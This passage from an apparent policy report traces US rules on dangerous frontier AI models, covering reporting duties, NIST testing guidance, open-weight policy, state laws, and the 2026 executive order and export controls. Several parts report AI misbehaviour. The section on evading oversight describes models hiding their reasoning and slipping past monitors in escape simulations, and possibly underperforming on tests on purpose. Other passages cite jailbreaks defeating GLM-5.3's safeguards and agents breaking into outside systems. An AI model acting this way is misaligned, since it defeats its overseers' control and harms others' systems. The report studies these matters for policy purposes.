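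MIRI proposed sorting the information by how secret it had to be. Training methods, the location of weights and the details of a company's defenses would get the strictest protection. Test results could go to selected agencies, and harmless general information could circulate more freely. This makes more sense than protecting all the information equally. It also shows a problem with Chaudhry's request for raw test data, which in biology could include the most dangerous answers that every leading model had produced. For data that a company could not share, he suggested reporting only the range and distribution of the results. That seems the better choice for biological weapons, with BIS asking for details only when a result was alarming.

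### Whether BIS could use what it collected

Fifteen companies reporting four times a year would have sent 60 notices, which is not many for a federal agency, but understanding them would have been harder. According to BIS's notice in the Federal Register, most of its industry surveys cover subjects such as employment, finances, production and supply chains. An analyst who knows those subjects well may not know whether a model's score on a virology test is alarming. CCIA and SIIA both warned that BIS might collect more than it could evaluate. MIRI, which wanted BIS to collect a great deal, told it to make sure it had the necessary security expertise.

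Much of the Commerce Department's expertise on testing was outside BIS, at the new AI Safety Institute within NIST, and MIRI wanted BIS to pass test results to the institute. IAPS thought BIS might eventually sort the reports and send urgent ones to the agencies that needed them. BIS's proposed rule had no provisions for passing on what BIS learned. It would have required companies to answer clarifying questions within a week, but it set no deadline for BIS to read the answers and did not require BIS to tell anyone if it learned that a model could help a beginner make a weapon.

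BIS had a lot of other work. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) counted more than 20 new rules on the bureau's spring 2025 agenda, on subjects from AI chips to metal powders for 3D printing. BIS did not say how many people would read the AI reports, so there is no way to tell whether it could have kept up with them.

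### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

The quarterly rule covered only American companies and people in the United States, who would have reported their own training runs. A company in Singapore that rented 50,000 chips in Virginia would not have had to report. Commerce dealt with such customers in a separate proposal in January 2024, which Mobile World Live described as a draft rule requiring American cloud companies to tell the government when overseas developers used their servers to train AI models.

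The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a serious threat from abroad regulate many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Barack Obama had declared such an emergency in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. Trump relied on it for Executive Order 13984, which he signed on his last full day in office in January 2021. The order told Commerce to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, because hackers had been renting American servers to hide where their attacks came from. Biden's order added the reports on AI training, and the 2024 proposal combined the two requirements.

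This gave Commerce a stronger power than it had under section 705 of the DPA. Besides collecting information, Commerce could impose "special measures" that restricted or banned cloud accounts for particular foreign customers or countries. BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, asked Commerce to consider more factors before imposing them. It also asked for clearer definitions and thresholds for the AI reports, and warned that the reports might conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that limits what a provider can tell the government about its customers without a warrant or similar legal process.

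There is no public sign that Commerce finished the cloud rule. Export Compliance Daily's highlights from the spring 2025 agenda do not mention it by name. They include an entry on cloud computing products under a program for securing technology supply chains, but nothing in the list connects that entry to the 2024 proposal. When Trump revoked Biden's order, Commerce was no longer instructed to collect the AI reports. Its instruction to identify foreign customers remained because it came from Trump's own 2021 order.

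### What became of the reports

Hinckley Allen expected a final version of the quarterly reporting rule within months, but BIS had not issued one when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the companies never had to file a quarterly report. That September the rule was still on BIS's agenda, listed at the final stage. This is weak evidence that anyone meant to complete it, because unfinished rules can stay on such lists for a long time. BIS could still have relied on the DPA, but it would have had to rewrite parts of the text, which cited the revoked order as one of its legal authorities.

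The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) confirms that companies answered the survey and reported their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. It is slightly surprising that they reported test results, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed that the reporting threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Either the companies reported tests of unreleased models or the survey also covered models below the threshold.

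Commerce did not disclose how many companies had answered, what they had found, or whether any official had acted on the answers. In an announcement celebrating the order's achievements, it said only that it had received the reports. Commerce had to withhold some of this information because the DPA forbids publishing the companies' answers, and officials could have privately warned a developer or another agency without leaving a public record. But Commerce could have published the number of companies, or described in general terms how it had used their answers, without revealing confidential information.

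## Testing models for the named dangers and deciding about open weights

Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of their red-team tests, but it did not require them to run any. Biden expected NIST to write guidance on testing, and the reports would then cover tests based on that guidance. Until it existed, a company had to report the results of any tests it had already conducted on biological weapons and three other dangers. BIS would have had no common scale for comparing results from a company that spent a year testing its model on virology with results from one that spent an afternoon.

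### What NIST and the Energy Department had to do

NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for red-team testing and a guide to developing models securely. It also had to start work on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models) for abilities that could cause harm. NIST has no power to regulate AI companies, so its guidelines were voluntary. Section 4.2 would still have given them some legal weight by making them the basis for compulsory reports.

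The Department of Energy had the same deadline to plan its own testing tools and testbeds, which are facilities for running repeatable tests. At a minimum, the tools had to cover nuclear, biological and chemical threats and dangers to critical infrastructure and energy security. They also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", meaning models somewhat better than the existing ones. The department was an obvious choice because it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Private testers cannot easily check a model's answers about warheads because the correct answers are secret.

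Section 4.4 added two studies. The Department of Homeland Security had to tell the president which types of model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and recommend ways to regulate or oversee the models' training, release and use. Section 4.2 gave nobody the power to restrict a model, but Biden was now asking Homeland Security for advice on doing so. The Defense Department had to pay the National Academies for a study of AI and biosecurity.

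### NIST's advice, applied to one model

NIST's AI Safety Institute published a first draft of the testing guidelines in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. More than 70 experts commented on the first, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft, known as AI 800-1, sets out seven objectives, which are easiest to follow through the example of a company planning a general model that is likely to be unusually good at biology.

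Before training, the company looks for a "proxy model", an already released model with similar abilities, and finds out how people have misused it. It then writes threat profiles, each describing a possible attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, the tasks where the model might help, and the resulting harm. NIST suggests considering, among others, a lone actor with little expertise, a trained scientist, and an organized violent group with some funding. The company then estimates the model's marginal risk, which is how much more likely and more harmful the model would make each attack compared with what the same people could do using existing tools.

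Next, the company decides which safeguards each dangerous ability would require and what it will do if they prove inadequate. Committing to a delay is easier at this stage than a week before the launch. The company also has to protect the weights. If a model would be safe only as long as nobody stole it, NIST advises the company to develop it only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft, and to change or halt the work if that risk grows.

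NIST next recommends testing the model, starting with cheap automated tests and paying for better ones if the results are worrying or unclear. The examples in the table are from NIST.

| Kind of test | Example from biology | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | The model answers questions with known answers | Knowing the answer does not make an experiment work |
| Questioning by an expert | A biosecurity expert plays a malicious user and grades the replies | The expert may understand advice that would confuse a beginner |
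| One step of a harmful task | Beginners use the model to carry out one difficult laboratory procedure | They might still fail at the next step |
| A safe substitute for the whole task | People use the model to make a harmless agent similar to a dangerous one | Slow and expensive, and the substitute may be easier or harder than the real thing |

If a model fails an inexpensive test whose questions are much easier than the real task, it probably cannot help much with that task. A high score is less conclusive, because a model may know a great deal of biology and still be poor at guiding someone through laboratory work.

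Testers should also try to get the best performance out of the model by rewording questions, giving it software tools or training it further, since an attacker may do the same. A separate red team then tries to get past the safeguards. NIST wants the team's members to have relevant expertise, no incentive to fail, and at least as much information as a real attacker. The company should consider waiving its terms of service for them so that they don't lose their accounts for trying to get past the safeguards.

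Before release, the company judges the risk that remains after its safeguards and leaves a margin of safety, because people will later find new ways to misuse the model. If the margin is too small, the company can limit or delay the release. After release, it watches for misuse, rewards people who report flaws, promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, and publishes an account of its methods.

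NIST does not specify how much risk is too much. It leaves that to each organization's "risk tolerances", so two companies could follow every step, get identical test results and make opposite decisions. That is normal for voluntary advice, but it would have been more awkward for BIS, which needed to compare the companies.

The software trade association SIIA thought the first draft assumed more knowledge than anyone had. It wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" if they lacked technical guidance on how to carry them out. NIST partly conceded the point in the second draft, writing that some objectives might be hard to achieve fully given the state of the science. It also said realistic testing is difficult because a company may lack the expertise and because faithfully imitating an attacker can itself be dangerous or unethical.

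### Protecting a model while building it

NIST finished its guide to secure development on time, in July 2024. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adds advice on AI to an existing NIST guide for ordinary software. It covers the work from collecting data to finishing the model, but not how companies run the model afterward.

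Much of the advice is about the weights. A developer should keep them apart from the training data, let as few people and programs as possible reach them, and allow only indirect access, so that an engineer could send the model a question but not copy the weights. Booth and colleagues suggest considering a ban on all human access to the weights. They also mention encryption, requiring several people to approve an action together, and using machines that aren't connected to any outside network.

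The guide covers tampering as well as theft. Nobody can find the effects of corrupted training data by reading billions of weights, so developers should check the data before using it, watch for unexpected changes, record where the model's components came from, and publish digital signatures so customers can confirm their copy is unaltered.

This advice is more concrete than AI 800-1 because software engineers have protected valuable files for decades. Its limits are also clearer, since Booth and colleagues address only cybersecurity, and a fully secured model could still help a customer cause great harm.

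### The institute after January 2025

When Trump revoked the order, NIST lost one of the authorities it had cited for the guidelines, but it left the second draft open for comment until March 15, 2025. NIST's list of the institute's publications and news since then includes no final version. The companies therefore never got the agreed tests provided for in section 4.2.

The institute survived under other names. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By March 2026, NIST (2026) described the center's focus as the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, and security. After an executive order of September 29, 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", it was renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super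 Intelligence. The updated version of *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer, cites the order.

The center's work changed less than its name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center still tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list covers most of the dangers named in the order but omits evasion of human oversight. The center also examines foreign models for hidden malicious behavior.

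Many of the center's published assessments since 2025 concern Chinese models with open weights, including several from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Anyone can download these models, so the center can test them without the developer's help.

NIST is still working on the basic methods. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, says that consistent practices for evaluating AI "are only beginning to emerge". On November 24, 2026, NIST asked for comments on another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with a model's help. It was what the order's drafters most needed to measure to assess their concern that models could help beginners make biological weapons. Comments on that draft are due in February 2027, more than two and a half years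 after the order's deadline for testing guidelines.

### Biological weapons

The best public evidence on beginners comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). It is the kind of study NIST recommended, with real people, a real laboratory and a safe substitute for the dangerous task. The researchers gave 153 novices a set of tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet.

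About 5.2 percent of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers combined the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

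The result is evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn an ordinary person into a competent virologist. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, which would matter if many people tried. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026. The participants had little laboratory experience, like the non-experts the order was concerned about, so the trial does not show how much a model might help a trained scientist.

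Developers have been more cautious in classifying their own models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the safeguards for its "High" level of biological capability as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known types and a higher one for novel types. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

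These classifications are consistent with the trial, because a company that adds safeguards when it cannot rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists. It accepts refusing some legitimate biologists to reduce the risk, which is sensible when the safeguards are a small burden and the harm could be enormous. By late 2026, the public evidence that AI gives beginners a large advantage in making biological weapons was weak. There was even less public evidence for radiological and nuclear weapons, partly because the government keeps the relevant knowledge secret.

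### Cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking is much stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (working methods of using a flaw to break into a system) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Finding and exploiting flaws across a wide range of targets is almost exactly what section 3(k) describes.

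The British and American government institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 for the same skills that summer. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a model a known vulnerability and records how often it builds a complete exploit. In September CAISI, the American institute, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

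Such models still carry out cyberattacks unreliably. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models. An attacker may need only one success, but staff at a real company might notice the failed attempts.

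Attacks outside the laboratory have increased too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and it thought ordinary good security would stop nearly all of them.

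Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. Attackers were exploiting about 1.4 percent of the vulnerabilities, much the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws had roughly doubled. Defenders made many of the new discoveries, and they can repair the flaws they find if they have enough programmers.

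When Biden signed the order, critics could fairly call this danger speculative. By late 2026 it had become an ordinary problem for security departments, serious but so far manageable.

### Evading oversight

The main official evidence on this danger is the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The institute reported that the leading models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. In simulations where researchers told models to escape from weak confinement, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute thought no other method could yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

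The researchers had instructed the models to do these things, so the findings concern ability and do not show that a model would try to deceive its supervisors on its own initiative. The order's definition is also about ability, and the evidence on that question has grown since NTIA judged the danger speculative in 2024.

Concealment also affects the other tests, because a model that recognized a test might underperform on purpose without any sign of this in its written reasoning. So a government that wants to rely on capability tests has a reason to study evasion, even if its officials worry only about hackers and terrorists.

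### NTIA's answer on open weights

The safeguards that NIST recommended depend heavily on the developer keeping control of the model, which it gives up when it publishes the weights.

In section 4.6 of the order, Biden asked for public consultation and a report on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights, acknowledging both the security risks and the "substantial benefits to innovation". Researchers can examine an open model in ways that a company's website does not allow, and a hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone.

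NTIA delivered the report in July 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA based this on marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. If an open model gives the same advice as a textbook, banning it doesn't make anyone safer. The comparison also has to include closed models, other open models, and the obstacles an attacker would face anyway, such as obtaining materials. NTIA added that a ban would make it harder to gather evidence, because outsiders could no longer study the models.

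NTIA proposed a three-stage monitoring system instead of restrictions. Officials would collect evidence about risks and benefits, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks crossed them. The government would keep a list of warning signs and possible responses for each risk, including unlikely ones. The responses could range from better email filters to a ban on publishing certain weights. NTIA admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to do this for many of the risks.

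Much of the warning about dangerous abilities in open models would come from closed ones. If the best closed model gains a dangerous ability this year, an open one will probably have it later, and NTIA called the interval the "policymaking runway". The government would have to impose any restrictions during that interval, because it may be impossible to withdraw an ability once someone has published a model that has it. NTIA therefore wanted the government to encourage audits of closed models, and to require them where it had the authority. The order's reports on red-team tests could have been a useful source of such warnings.

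NTIA also doubted that size was a good way to choose which open models to watch. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had beaten the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, although only the larger model met the order's minimum size.

### The argument since then

Events in 2026 tested NTIA's idea. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 four months later, in August. Epoch AI measured open models' lag behind the best closed models in cyber capability at six to seven months. By either measure, the government would have had less than a year to notice the ability, agree on a response and carry it out. BIS needed about that long to get from its first survey to a proposed rule.

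Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, concluded that the release of GLM-5.3 had significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai. But CAISI's separate assessment supports the claim about the model's ability, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit from that ability too.

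Supporters of open models can point to the British agency's finding that some of the attackers were using illegally resold access to models, so withholding weights does not by itself keep a model away from criminals. An American restriction also would not have applied to Z.ai, so it would have stopped American companies from publishing comparable models while leaving GLM-5.3 available to everyone. NTIA had warned in 2024 that restrictions would depend heavily on other countries agreeing to them.

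That is a strong argument against restricting American models no more capable than GLM-5.3. It is weaker for a model much more capable than any already published, because the marginal risk of releasing it could be large. The case for waiting for evidence is also weaker for such a model, since the clearest evidence of harm would arrive after the weights had spread.

When officials assess only the marginal risk of each release, they can miss risk that builds up over several releases. If each of five successive open models makes a harmful task 20 percent easier than the one before, no single model looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but together they make the task about two and a half times as easy. Officials could avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2023.

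NTIA's decision was reasonable given the evidence in July 2024, when open models had shown no ability dangerous enough to justify a ban. Its harder recommendation was to build an office that could recognize when the evidence had changed. CAISI's assessments partly serve this purpose for hacking, although they have appeared after the models' release.

A developer can give defenders more time to prepare by offering a model through its own servers first and publishing the weights later, as NIST suggested in AI 800-1. Six months of limited access would give programmers time to repair many of the software flaws the model can find. The delay would help less with biological risks, because the protections NIST mentions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, depend on many laboratories and suppliers changing how they work.

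## Revoking the category and replacing it

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. In it, he accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" but gave no reason specific to AI. But during his campaign, he had pledged to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

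Executive Order 14179, issued three days later, gave a fuller explanation, describing existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. In an accompanying summary, the White House objected to "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. That is hard to reconcile with section 4.2, which affected few companies and cost them little. The objection makes more sense if the White House was worried about what the reports might lead to.

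### What the revocation left in place

The definition in section 3(k) and the interim thresholds existed only in the order, so they lost their force as soon as it was revoked. Commerce kept its power under the Defense Production Act because that power did not come from the order.

Agencies had also finished much of the work Biden had assigned them, and revoking his order did not withdraw their reports and guidance. Executive Order 14179 therefore directed three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It gave OMB 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI. The replacements, issued in April 2025, still required agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits, so Biden's rules on uses of AI survived better than his rules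 on models.

The Trump administration ended the duty to report on dangerous abilities within hours of taking office, but some testing of models continued because it had never depended on section 4.2. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let NIST examine their major models before and after release, though the Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not make the results public or include every leading developer. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan assigned NIST's renamed center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

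### Where 10^26 survived

The order's compute threshold outlasted the order, mostly in state law.

| Text | Models covered | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal export rule, January 2025 | Closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more | Get a license before exporting the weights | BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule |
| California's SB 53 | Foundation models above 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
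| New York's RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | AI systems above 10^26 | Take part in federal testing before release | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |

BIS issued the export rule a week before Trump took office. It added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of goods and technologies that need an export license, with an exception for companies from the United States and 18 close partners if they met security conditions. It exempted open weights, and closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download something better. The rule brought the order's threshold of 10^26 operations into export control, where the term "dual-use" originated. BIS abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days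 before companies had to comply.

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating ...". The order used the same words but did not specify whether later training counts toward the total. California's law includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes. So if a company trains another developer's model further and the total passes the threshold, the company has apparently made a frontier model.

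The law's heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send summaries of the risks from using their own models internally to the state. All frontier developers have to publish basic information when they release a model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

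California kept close versions of the order's three dangers: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. Under the order, a model belonged to the category only if it was very good at something of this kind. California instead uses compute to decide which models are covered, and requires their developers to look for these dangers. This is better because a company knows its obligations before it knows whether its model is dangerous.

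The compute threshold still leaves out capable models such as GPT-5. Each year, starting in 2027, state officials must recommend any needed updates to the definitions, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

New York legislators tried to regulate distilled models. Their RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, covered models trained with "greater than 10^26 computational operations" at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as models distilled from them for more than $5 million. The $5 million threshold would have excluded the $500,000 model described earlier. The bill also prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the text much closer to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's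 for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, used the same phrase about computing power in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would go much further than Biden's order by requiring developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and fining them at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. The Congressional Research Service mentions other proposals for mandatory testing before release, including H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act.

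The state laws have an uncertain future. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state regulation of AI, and that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a single national standard. An executive order can direct government lawyers to challenge a state law in court but cannot repeal it, whereas Congress can override it with a federal law.

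### The order of June 2026

The administration began to reconsider after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the accounting firm EY, the administration announced on May 5 that NIST's center had reached voluntary agreements with several leading developers to examine their models before release. Trump canceled a May 21 signing ceremony for a new executive order because he disliked the text and, as Newsday reported, did not want to do anything that might get in the way of America's lead over China.

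Under the canceled draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access to new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the final version cut this to about a month. Trump signed it on June 2 without a ceremony.

Most of Executive Order 14409 is about defending computer systems. It tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. It also tells prosecutors to give priority to people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 creates the new category of model. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

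1. Agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.
2. They set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the standard.
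4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order gives no further definition. It sets no minimum size or compute threshold, and it does not require a model to be general. A narrow program that only broke into computers could therefore qualify. The ability to teach a beginner to grow a pathogen would not make a model qualify.

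The wording about the NSA director is ambiguous. "Such a determination" follows a phrase about determining the threshold, so it could mean only that the director sets the threshold. Most readers have taken it to mean that the director also decides which models cross it. On that reading, the Federation of American Scientists objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the same official writes and applies the standard, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both changes look sensible, and neither would require the government to publish the tests.

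The order does not describe the 30 days as a review before public release, though press reports often did. If a developer finished a model on September 1 and gave the government access that day, it could share the model with a few trusted partners on October 1, after a full 30-day review. The order sets no date for releasing the model to everyone else and no limit on how long the partners' privileged access can last. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) warns that the government and a developer could keep a model within that circle indefinitely.

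Section 3(c) says the section does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security points out that Trump could not have created such a requirement in this order, because he invoked no statute that would allow it. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order does not even compel companies to share information, which Biden's order did.

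The denial is also limited to what section 3 authorizes. A later provision preserves any authority that agencies have under other laws, such as the export control statute, which the Commerce Department administers.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, ten days after the order, Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Commerce uses these letters to notify one company that it needs a license for particular goods or technology, without issuing a general rule. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world.

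Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the directive covered foreigners in the United States as well as people abroad, and that it extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans.

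Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented because it covered access to a model as well as the model itself. The abandoned January 2025 rule covered sending model weights abroad, so it would not have stopped a customer in Paris from using a model hosted in Virginia.

The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic said the letter cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The company would have had limited ability to challenge it in court, because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

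Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. On June 26 it let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5, as Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reported. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that Lutnick cited a BIS evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk that goods reach unauthorized customers.

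Fortune (2026) quoted him giving a different explanation, that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic had added safeguards. These accounts may all be true, but another developer could not learn from them what it would have to do to avoid the same letter.

Export controls brought BIS much closer to being able to stop a release than the Defense Production Act had, as long as the model had foreign users and the company could not distinguish them from its other users. The government also did not need the new category to restrict the two models. The letter went out seven weeks before the NSA's threshold was due, when neither model had been designated.

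On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. The company said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news because he had planned an open launch. Twelve days later, on July 8, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress.

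### A rulebook that nobody published

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. The following Monday, the White House said it had met the deadline but did not disclose the framework's contents. The order makes the benchmark classified but does not require the framework to be secret. An official told Axios that the fact that such documents were unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft.

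Some details of the framework came out after the White House met with the largest companies on August 4. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, collected them from news reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor the risk. Companies would submit models close to launch rather than early versions. During review, the model would sit in a high-security environment that logs in detail who uses it, and even the developer's staff would have limited access.

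That last condition could be useful because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a dangerous model can do damage during that time. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another company's systems, partly with the help of an unreleased model. But a review of at most 30 days, starting when the model is nearly ready to launch, would miss most of that internal use.

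Models with open weights are apparently exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) first reported the plan. The exemption spares small developers a review, and a voluntary American process was unlikely to attract the Chinese companies that publish the most capable open models. Exempting American companies' open models is still an odd choice, because nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one.

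According to Nolan, some small companies also worried that the exemption would lead customers to prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's approval, and others were unsure whether they could submit an open model if they wanted to.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether a company that joins may also show its models to a foreign government. The second question would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests many of the same models.

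### A promise in place of a rule

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

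The accord covers dangers that Executive Order 14409 leaves out. It mentions biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and the companies are supposed to ensure that their models do not break into systems in unintended ways. Several signatories had just disclosed that their models had done this during tests. Most of the dangers in Biden's definition were now back in a presidential document, but companies had no duty under it to report anything to the government.

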